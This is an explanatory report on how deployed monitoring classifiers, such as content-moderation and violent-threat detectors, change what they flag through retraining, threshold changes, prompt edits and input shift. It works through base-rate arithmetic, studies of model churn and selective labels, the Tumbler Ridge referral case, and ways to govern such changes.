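# How deployed monitoring classifiers change what they flag, and how those changes can be governed

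## What a monitoring classifier flags and the four ways it can change

A monitoring classifier is a computer program that scores messages, images, faces, payments or people and flags some of them. Social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. Banks use them to find suspicious transactions, police forces to compare passing faces with a watch list, and AI companies to find users who may be planning to hurt someone. A flag rarely decides the outcome by itself, but it determines whom a reviewer, a bank or the police will look at next.

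What a classifier flags can change long after deployment. Sometimes the operator or a supplier deliberately changes the software. Sometimes the software stays the same, but the people or content it monitors change.

### One message, from input to consequence

Suppose a chatbot user types "He'll be sorry on Friday." OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines how the company handles possible threats of violence like this one. Technical documents from OpenAI and Meta give much of the detail.

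The classifier's input may be a single message or include much more. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a template from Meta that includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts along with the content. The same sentence posted by two accounts can therefore get different scores.

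The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation models describes one score for each category of content, with higher values for greater confidence that the content belongs in that category. The guide's example is a still from a war film, which gets a violence score above 0.8. That score is correct, even though nobody is in danger, because the category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury.

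Next comes the score threshold, the score at or above which an item gets a flag. Liu and colleagues write the rule as

flag = 1 if P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

where q is the input, P(y = 1 | q) is the model's probability that the content breaks the policy, and τ is the threshold. They set τ on a validation set, a batch of examples with known answers, to meet a target for errors or for their cost. The threshold thus records which mistakes the operator would rather make.

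When the classifier flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the usual consequences, which include warnings and restricting or closing the account, and says users can appeal. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation, and some of those are referred to the police. The count in Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) comes from OpenAI, which gave no baseline, so it doesn't show whether referrals are rising.

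Many pipelines contain more than one classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content related to biology and self-harm, which a slower model then assesses. Changing a fast classifier therefore changes what the slower model receives.

### Where language-model classifiers differ

Developers build a traditional classifier by collecting thousands of examples that people have labelled under some policy, then training it to find a boundary between the labels. The classifier is never given the policy text. OpenAI notes that developers have to retrain the classifier to change the policy.

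A language-model classifier takes two inputs each time it runs, the content and a policy prompt, which is the written instructions that tell the model what to flag. The operator changes the criteria by editing the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes how this removes a protection against misreadings. When one annotator misreads a policy, thousands of other labels dilute the mistake, but a prompt has no similar protection. The usual way to check that the model applies the prompt as intended is to compare its decisions with human ones.

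Language-model classifiers can have score thresholds too, as Meta's do. A model that reasons before it answers has often settled on an answer by the time it produces the label, so its scores bunch near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues spread the scores out by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same item and averaging the results. Without such a correction, a small change to the threshold presumably has little effect, and the prompt mostly determines what gets flagged.

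The prompt goes to a base model, which another company may train, host and replace. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how several services handled content on social issues. It found that OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek's models changed over time in what they refused or flagged, while OpenAI's dedicated moderation classifier stayed constant between public updates. A classifier built on a hosted model could change along with it, though the study did not test that. An operator can avoid depending on a hosted model by downloading an open-weight one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and running its own copy.

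### The flagged set and the effective criteria

The flagged set consists of the items a classifier flags over a given period. The effective criteria are the rule the system applies in practice, as shown by its flags, even if that rule differs from its written policy.

A written policy fixes neither of them. For example, a policy might say "detect threats of violence". In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points out that any such system needs a line somewhere between a person roleplaying, a person discussing a fantasy and a person who might be serious. The people who label the examples, choose the threshold or write the prompt decide where that line goes, because the policy doesn't specify it.

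In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that models can score equally under the same policy and still flag different posts. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several models the full policy text. Two of the models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, each had an F1 score of 0.52 on a random sample and 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. (F1 combines the share of harmful posts found with the share of flags that are right; 1 is perfect.) But qwen3.5 often labelled content safe that gemma4 labelled rude. When the researchers asked for reasons, gemma4's output more often cited the definition of rudeness, and qwen3.5's more often cited the exceptions to it. These reasons may not reveal what produced a label, but because the labels differ, the models' effective criteria do too.

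Bluesky's own system departs from its published policy in the other direction, by missing violations. The annotators reviewed 1,000 posts that it had left alone but that closely resembled posts it had moderated, and judged that 34.6% broke the rules. The researchers chose those posts as likely misses, so the figure doesn't represent Bluesky as a whole.

Four quantities describe how well a flagged set fits a rule. An item is "in scope" if it truly falls under the rule.

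- The base rate is the share of all monitored items that are in scope.
- The true-positive rate is the share of in-scope items that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of out-of-scope items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in scope.

In the random Bluesky sample, the base rate of harmful posts was 2.7%. Google's gemini3.5 flagged 67% of them with a precision of 0.55, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Because harmful posts were so rare, even this low rate meant that nearly half of its flags were wrong.

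### Four routes of change

An operator can retrain the classifier on new examples or replace it with another model. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI's early internal tests of a new classifier for child sexual abuse images suggested it could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. Churn, the share of items that two versions of a classifier label differently, can be high even when both find the same number of abusive images. Retraining also affects a supplier's customers. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so rules they have built on its scores may need recalibration.

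Moving the threshold changes what is flagged without changing the model. An image that scores 0.85 is flagged at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Editing one number in a settings file applies the new threshold to every item at once.

Editing the prompt can have an effect of similar size. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to a prompt that had held only short descriptions of each label, flagging rates roughly halved on the same posts with the same models. Across all the prompt versions, 95 to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same, but when only 2.7% of posts are harmful, changing the other 4 or 5% of decisions can alter much of the flagged set. Operators can also use examples as instructions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that labels new content by its resemblance to a library of past cases, so the operator can change the criteria by editing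 the library, without changing the models. In its test set of 50,000 social media notes, a change of policy gives 10,000 notes a different label.

Input shift is a change in the people or content being scored while the classifier stays the same. The Bluesky experiment did not follow a shift over time, but two of its samples illustrate the effect. With the same prompt, gemini3.5 had a precision of 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% of which were harmful, and 0.55 on random posts. An operator who moved the model from moderated posts to random ones would see the share of wrong flags rise from 12% to 45%.

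Retraining a classifier produces a new model file, moving its threshold changes a setting, and editing its prompt changes the text. A careful operator can log all three with a date, though Palla and colleagues warn that prompt edits are hard to track and that this hinders audits. When a supplier replaces a base model, the record of the change is in the supplier's systems, and the operator may see only the old name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten releases under one DeepSeek model name in nineteen months. Input shift leaves no trace in the software and appears only if somebody keeps statistics such as the daily number of flags or the share of them that reviewers dismiss.

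A change is silent if it alters what a classifier flags and the operator does not disclose it with a version and a date. A change recorded only in an internal log is still silent to outsiders.

### Scope drift and loss of accuracy

A classifier loses accuracy when it makes more mistakes in applying an unchanged rule. For example, it may miss threats it used to catch because users have invented new slang. Scope drift occurs when the criteria it applies in practice move away from those that somebody authorised or announced.

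A classifier's measured accuracy can rise even as it starts flagging people it was never permitted to flag. For example, a regulator might permit a company to flag threats of violence. The company might later tell its annotators to count admiration for past killers as a threat, retrain the classifier, and measure 95% accuracy on a test set with the new labels, up from 85% on the old one. The classifier would now also flag people who have threatened nobody and whom the permission never covered.

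Accuracy measures agreement with a set of labels, so it cannot reveal the drift here, because the labels changed too. A test set from the time of the original permission could reveal it, as could rereading flagged items against the original wording. Even these checks are somewhat imprecise, since careful annotators do not always agree on what a rule covers.

Scope drift does not include a widening that the company announces. Rijo reports that OpenAI will withhold practical weapons details from teenagers even where there is no sign of violent intent, and that it may end chats fixated on violence. People may object to these rules, but OpenAI has stated them. Systematic errors are harder to classify. Leyton-Brown recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed a child in the bath. Such errors are a fault of design or approval if the classifier made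 them from its first day, but they amount to a new criterion, and so to scope drift, if it began making them regularly after an update.

### The score threshold and the escalation criterion

The score threshold determines which items the classifier flags. The escalation criterion, which people often apply by judgement, determines what happens to a flagged item. Saying that a user was "flagged to police" conflates the two.

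A Canadian case shows why they need to be kept separate. In June 2025 OpenAI's detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for the "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered alerting the police, but did not because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its standard for a referral, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

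OpenAI then wrote to Canadian ministers that it had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago". A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for an account to be referred, and the company said it would now refer the same account. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

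The classifier need not have changed at any point in this sequence. The same conversation with the same flag led to a ban under one criterion and would lead to a police referral under the next, and an auditor who checked only the model and its threshold would have missed the difference. OpenAI cited privacy and the distress of an unannounced police visit as reasons for the old criterion, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Leyton-Brown expects the stricter regime to catch more people by mistake.

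### Permission for a system that changes

Permission applies to a system as it was described when a legislature passed a statute, a court or city council approved a deployment, or users accepted a published policy. The system then changes. OpenAI says it keeps revising its detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria. It also often launches new models under stricter policies, which it then adjusts as it learns more about the risks. After the Tumbler Ridge letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the company's commitments, as BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports.

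Freezing the software would not solve this, because input shift alters the flagged set of even a frozen classifier, and an operator may have to retrain just to keep the effective criteria the same. The people who gave permission need change control, which means rules on who may change a system and what tests, approval and records are required. Such rules depend on some definition of a material change, meaning a change large enough, under a stated test, to require disclosure, new testing or new approval.

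Several instruments can support them. An approval board is a body whose consent or advice the operator must obtain before a change takes effect. An update log is a dated public record of changes to a deployed system. A versioned commitment is a published cryptographic fingerprint that ties an operator to one exact version of a classifier and its settings. All of these cover changes that somebody makes to the system, so they miss input shift unless the operator also watches what the classifier flags.

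Evidence on how classifiers change what they flag comes from arithmetic, controlled experiments, outside measurements of live services, and case reports. Evidence on governing those changes comes from legal texts, technical prototypes, and records of change plans, approval boards and update logs.

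## The arithmetic of thresholds, populations and retrained models

In an invented example, a service carries 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are threats of violence that its policy covers. Its classifier flags 90% of those threats and 0.5% of everything else. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones, or 5,895 in total, so only 15.3% of the flags are correct. The same arithmetic applies to any monitoring classifier.

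If N is the number of messages a day, b the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

flags per day = N × [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

precision = b × TPR ÷ [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

Precision is low here because threats are rare. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a random message is in scope, multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. In the example, the odds that a message is in scope are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 180, so the odds that a flag is right are 180 to 999. For half the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. With a true-positive rate of 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, less than a fifth of the current one.

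Computer security researchers have long known this. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument about software that detects network intruders, and finds that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes the same point about screening air passengers, where even extremely accurate systems wrongly flag many people.

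The table gives the starting point and the effect of each change to the threshold or the population.

| Situation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 | 15.3% |
| Lower threshold (rates of 95% and 2%) | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 | 4.5% |
| Only 200 messages in scope | 180 | 4,999 | 5,179 | 3.5% |
| Group with a 3% false-positive rate sends 5% of messages | 900 | 6,244 | 7,144 | 12.6% |
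| The same group sends 20% of messages | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which raises the true-positive rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 2%. The classifier now catches 50 more threats a day and produces 14,985 more wrong flags, about 300 for each extra threat it catches. If the operator hires no more reviewers, each flag gets less than a third of the attention it got before.

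Raising the threshold has limits too. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone with at least a set number of suspicious attributes. As that number rises, false positives fall very quickly. Beyond a certain point the system also starts to miss real targets, and precision may then improve slowly or level off. Precision approaches 100% only when the system flags almost nobody.

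The area under the curve (AUC), a common accuracy figure, does not reflect threshold changes. It is the probability that a random in-scope item scores higher than a random out-of-scope one. This probability depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, so an operator could report the same AUC for the first two rows of the table. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major validation studies of tools that assess defendants before trial typically report AUC but rarely report precision at the threshold in use.

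### Changing the population

If the operator keeps the original settings but the number of threats falls from 1,000 a day to 200, the daily number of flags falls by only 12%, while precision drops from 15.3% to 3.5%. Someone who watched only the number of flags might not notice the change, but it would show in the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, which would rise from about 85% to 97%.

The mix of users can also change. Suppose 5% of messages come from fans of a violent video game, and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of their harmless messages because it misreads their jokes. Everyone else's false-positive rate is still 0.5%. Assume that threats are equally common in both groups and that the classifier catches 90% of them in each. If the fans' share of messages grows to 20%, wrong flags rise by 60%, and the fans' share of wrong flags rises from 24% to 60%.

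The chance that a harmless message is flagged stays at 3% for fans and 0.5% for everyone else, but the overall false-positive rate rises from 0.625% to 1%. An operator who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the model had deteriorated and retrain it. Separate rates for each group would show what had happened, provided the operator knew which groups to measure.

Distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines several types in terms of an input x and its true label y. In the worked example, x is a message and y is whether it's in scope.

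In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Threats become more or less common, but threats and harmless messages each look the same as before. The fall from 1,000 threats to 200 is a label shift. The calculation could reuse the old true-positive and false-positive rates because they depend only on what each kind of message looks like.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The growth of the gaming group is a covariate shift if the classifier's input includes enough about the account to identify the group. If the input is only the text, the same growth also lowers the probability that "I'll kill you tonight" is a real threat, because a larger share of the people who write it are joking.

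That second effect resembles a concept shift, in which p(y | x) changes but p(x) does not. For example, 300 of the 900 correctly flagged messages might contain a phrase that used to be a threat and is now a popular song lyric. The classifier would flag the same 5,895 messages, but its precision would fall to 10.2%. The same formula describes the earlier example of annotators who start counting admiration for past killers as a threat. An auditor can't tell from the labels alone whether the world or the rule changed, so they also need dated copies of the labelling instructions.

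Several shifts can happen together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) proves that any sequence of label and covariate shifts produces a combined shift that can be described both as a label shift followed by a covariate shift and as the reverse. Data from before and after the combined shift therefore don't show which came first.

### Retraining without a change in accuracy

Suppose the operator retrains the classifier, and the new version has the same true-positive rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 0.5%. It still produces 5,895 flags a day with a precision of 15.3%, but most of the messages it flags may be different from those the old version flagged.

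Each version misses 100 of the 1,000 threats. If they miss different ones, they have 800 correct flags in common. Their wrong flags may not overlap at all, because each version wrongly flags only 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless messages. The two versions may therefore share as few as 800 of the 5,895 messages each flags, so the update could change 86% of the flagged set without changing any of the accuracy figures.

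Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a general limit on this kind of disagreement. When two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers about the same item, one of them must be wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the two classifiers' errors added together. They write the limit as

δ ≤ 2R + ε

where δ is the largest share of items on which the two can disagree, R is the first classifier's error rate and ε is how much higher the second one's error rate may be. In the worked example each version makes 5,095 errors and ε is zero. The limit is 10,190 messages, or 1.02% of the day's traffic, and the case with 800 shared flags reaches it exactly. A churn of 1% sounds negligible, but the classifier flags only 0.6% of messages to begin with, so it's enough to replace most of the flagged set.

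This is an extreme bound, not a forecast. If the two versions' errors were statistically independent, they would share about 835 flags, slightly more than the minimum. Real versions should share far more, because they usually have much of their training data and design in common and so tend to make many of the same mistakes. The number of shared flags could be anywhere from 800 to all 5,895, and only measurements of churn can narrow that range.

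Marx and colleagues give a small example in which the bound holds exactly. Four classifiers each label 75 of 100 points correctly, and any two of them differ on 50 points. They also examined records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from it for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was used. Marx and colleagues searched for the models that differed most, so ordinary retraining would probably change fewer predictions.

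Who is wrongly flagged matters as much as how many people are. One version of a classifier might wrongly flag teenagers who quote song lyrics, and the next might be just as accurate but wrongly flag journalists who report on threats. Unchanged accuracy figures are therefore not evidence that the criteria are unchanged. A better check is to run both versions on the same messages and count how many they classify differently, which requires no labels. Someone can then read a sample of those messages and compare them with the authorised wording.

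### Labels that depend on earlier flags

Retraining requires labels, which in many systems come from the reviewers who check flagged messages. In the worked example, reviewers see 5,895 messages a day and find 900 threats. They never see the other 994,105 messages, which include the 100 threats the classifier missed.

This problem is called selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as occurring when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, so that labels exist only for a non-random part of the population. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give a definitive test only to selected patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) reviews the literature and finds examples of selective labels in content moderation, policing and financial auditing.

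Reviewed flags are enough to calculate precision but not the true-positive rate. Suppose the number of threats doubles to 2,000 because a new group starts using a code that the classifier always misses. The classifier still finds 900 threats, so the number of flags and the precision barely change, but its true-positive rate falls from 90% to 45%. If the operator retrains only on reviewed flags, the new version gets no examples of the code.

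*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that a model's average error over the whole population can't be determined from selectively labeled data without further assumptions. One is that labeled and unlabeled cases with the same recorded features resemble each other. Another is that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. A strict threshold violates the second assumption because messages below it are never reviewed.

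The operator can fix this by also sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged messages. But a sample of 10,000 would contain only one missed threat on average, and reviewers would have to read thousands of private messages that gave no cause for suspicion.

Selective labels can also make a system's errors grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a police department with one officer and two areas. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area, which represent recorded crimes. Every day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

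If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area, whereas a split in proportion to crime would send only 52% there.

The researchers then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because those records don't depend on where officers patrol. If both kinds of record get equal weight, the urn model implies a share of about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high. User reports could do the same for a social network, but a private conversation with a chatbot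 usually has no second person who could report it.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there before updating the model. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions. The correction works because the officer always has some chance of visiting each area, so it would not help with messages that have no chance of review. Ensign and colleagues also assume that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true crime rates, and they warn that the correction may fail if this assumption is wrong.

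### People who react to the classifier

Feedback can also change the behaviour or outcomes that a classifier measures. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences what it predicts. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish shifts caused by a model's deployment from external ones, such as an ageing population. On a messaging service, users might learn that a phrase leads to bans and switch to another, and the operator would then see an input shift that its own classifier had caused.

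Perdomo and colleagues ask whether repeated retraining eventually settles on one model in such conditions. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the operator deploys that model. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that appeared under the previous model. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) gives the same model.

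They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the error function curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the function's slope can change. Retraining settles down if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. The proof also requires an error function with a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have.

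If people react strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen if users abandoned a code phrase whenever the classifier flagged it and returned to it whenever a retrained version stopped flagging it. Each version would fit the data from the previous round, and the effective criteria would flip at every update.

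A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model generates never contradict it. Another model may make fewer errors, but the operator would have to deploy it to find out. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that an operator who knew in detail how people would respond could simulate many rounds of retraining before deploying anything.

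Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about strong feedback. He assumes that the average outcome for an input x is s(x) + βf(x), where s(x) is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, f(x) is the current model's score, and β is now the strength of the feedback. If the operator trains with a penalty δ on large scores, then

new score = [s(x) + βf(x)] ÷ (1 + δ)

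When feedback is positive, a large enough penalty makes the scores converge to s(x) ÷ (1 + δ − β) under repeated retraining, whatever their starting values. The scores then rank messages by the stable signal, however strong the feedback was.

Under this result, the ranking can be right even though the size of the scores changes. With β = 1 and δ = 2, every score settles at half its signal, so a message with a signal of 0.9 scores 0.45 and falls below a threshold of 0.8. Hardt also assumes that every kind of input remains in the training data. A classifier trained only on reviewed flags violates that assumption, so his guarantee doesn't cover it.

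Reactions also distort the measurements that might reveal a problem. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts which hospital patients will need to return within 30 days. Doctors schedule follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, and the appointments prevent some of the returns. The warnings about those patients then look wrong, so the model's measured precision falls.

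The same would happen to a classifier that predicts attacks instead of identifying threatening messages. Suppose 900 of its 5,895 flags were for people who would otherwise have carried out an attack, and police visits stopped half of them. The measured precision would be 7.6% instead of 15.3%. A classifier that labels messages avoids this problem, since a visit doesn't change what somebody wrote.

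Feng and colleagues compared six ways of monitoring the hospital model, plus a naive method that ignored the effect of the appointments, in simulations where patients' risks suddenly changed. The naive method raised the alarm fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because deployment had already lowered the measured precision, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. The most reliable methods checked whether the model's risk estimates were too extreme for particular groups of patients. Randomly assigning some of the appointments helped only with certain kinds of change. More accurate models can be harder to monitor because doctors who trust them leave few high-risk patients untreated for comparison.

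Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. This suggests that the more effectively an operator acts on a monitoring classifier's flags, the less the operator may be able to learn from the resulting data about whether the flags were right.

### The sizes that theory leaves open

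Theory can't show how large any of these effects are in deployed systems. The formulas give exact answers once the rates are known, but operators who review only flagged items don't know their true-positive rate or base rate. Under the bound on retraining, two versions of a classifier could share nearly all their flags or very few. The results on feedback depend on how strongly people react, which the simulations don't measure. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested their theory on real credit data but had to assume how applicants would change their behaviour to get a loan.

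## Experiments on retraining and replacing a classifier

Experiments can measure some of the effects whose size theory doesn't determine. Researchers run two versions of a classifier on the same items and count how often their outputs differ. The items are mostly posts, essays and test questions collected in advance rather than traffic from a live service.

### Churn and negative flips

In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, defined churn as a quantity that engineers could measure and reduce. They point out that the same gain in accuracy can come with very different amounts of churn. Suppose the old version is right about 90% of items and the new one about 91%. At best, the new version keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1% of items, so churn is 1%. At worst, it fixes all the old errors, which were 10% of items, and makes new ones on another 9%,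 so churn is 19%.

High churn also makes it harder to tell whether the new version is better. In the best case every changed answer is an improvement, and an engineer who labels 10 of them has enough evidence. In the worst case only 10 of every 19 changes are improvements, and the engineer has to label almost 1,000.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the harmful part of churn, called negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, between 0% and 9% of the items could be negative flips.

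Recent language models still produce negative flips, where a new version gets wrong what the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open-weight models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, depending on the update, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those. The old model's low confidence explained only some of the negative flips, and no other warning sign worked best for every task and update.

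### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even retraining on identical data can change which posts a classifier flags. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, using classifiers that label text toxic or not toxic. They trained one model 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 runs whose accuracy was no more than a small margin below that of a published reference model. The same procedure with a second model and the Jigsaw dataset left 16 of 20 runs.

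The researchers ran these models on four datasets of toxic and harmless text and measured disagreement in two ways. The first is the average share of items on which a pair of models disagree, which is the churn to expect if an operator replaces one model with another. The second is the share of items on which at least two models in the group disagree.

| Test data | ToxiGen models, average pair | ToxiGen models, any two of 35 | Jigsaw models, average pair | Jigsaw models, any two of 16 |
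|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

The paper's headline figure is that about a third of decisions depended on the seed. That share can only grow as researchers add models to the group, so it overstates how many decisions a single update would change. The 8.3% and 6.9% figures are better estimates of churn.

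Pairs of models disagreed on only 6.8% of ToxiGen's test items. The models were about 85% accurate, so a pair could have disagreed on up to 30% of the items, and would have disagreed on about 25% if their errors had been independent. The observed 6.8% implies that each model shared roughly three quarters of its errors with the other model in the pair.

The models disagreed more about texts attacking some groups than others. Among the ToxiGen models, 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people got conflicting decisions, compared with around 30% of texts attacking women or men. The gaps were larger among the Jigsaw models, where the share for racist texts was more than double the share for texts attacking women or men. Because these groups are the targets of the speech, the immediate effect is that some get less predictable protection. People who write the texts could be affected too, since communities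 sometimes use hostile-sounding words among themselves.

The models' classifications conflicted more often on texts that human annotators had disagreed about, but they also conflicted on texts that every annotator had agreed about, so ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain the conflicts.

### When a supplier replaces the base model

An operator that relies on a hosted language model may get a new version without retraining anything. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update from the older model to the newer one. They classified 1,000 public comments and 174 GitHub discussions using four prompts that asked for a label of "toxic" or "non-toxic".

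Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Updating from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the public comments by 11.8 percentage points on average but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8 points. An operator who tested that update on only one kind of text would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Customers using the general name gpt-3.5-turbo received one of the updates without notice. With the simplest prompt, accuracy on the public comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1%. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been 95.9% accurate. If every reply was a usable label, most of the errors must have been wrong flags, and the update added at least 55 of them. With a prompt that included two examples, the same update raised accuracy from 73.3% to 77.4%.

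Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Such negative flips occurred in 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose. In 63.8% of negative flips, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so an engineer who rechecked only borderline items would have missed most of them. On GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the dataset but 90% of the negative flips, and severely toxic discussions were overrepresented among the toxic ones that flipped.

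The GPT-3.5 models are old, and the closest newer experiments concern language models that grade written work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive model versions as essay graders. Its hypothesis was that an update would make grading stricter or more lenient without changing how well the grades agreed with the reference scores. Strictness shifted in all five cases, but none of the updates passed the test for unchanged agreement. One update to Anthropic's Sonnet model improved agreement and the next reduced it. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes in the surrounding software may have contributed to these results.

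Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided that uncertainty by using fixed copies of open-weight models to score a fixed set of machine-learning proposals. An update to Qwen made its scores more lenient. An update to Mistral-Small also raised the average score slightly, but it changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Since 93% of the scores were identical, tiny differences or the rule for breaking ties may have determined much of that selection. A monitoring classifier whose scores bunch near its threshold could be just as unstable. Neither study tested moderation, so they support the general finding that updates change individual decisions, but they don't establish how often decisions would change in a monitoring classifier.

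### Whether churn matters if the new version is better

One objection is that operators should welcome churn when the new version makes fewer mistakes. A classifier can't improve without changing some of its answers, so some churn is unavoidable. A classifier that never changes keeps making the same mistakes about the same people, while churn at least gives them a chance of being classified correctly.

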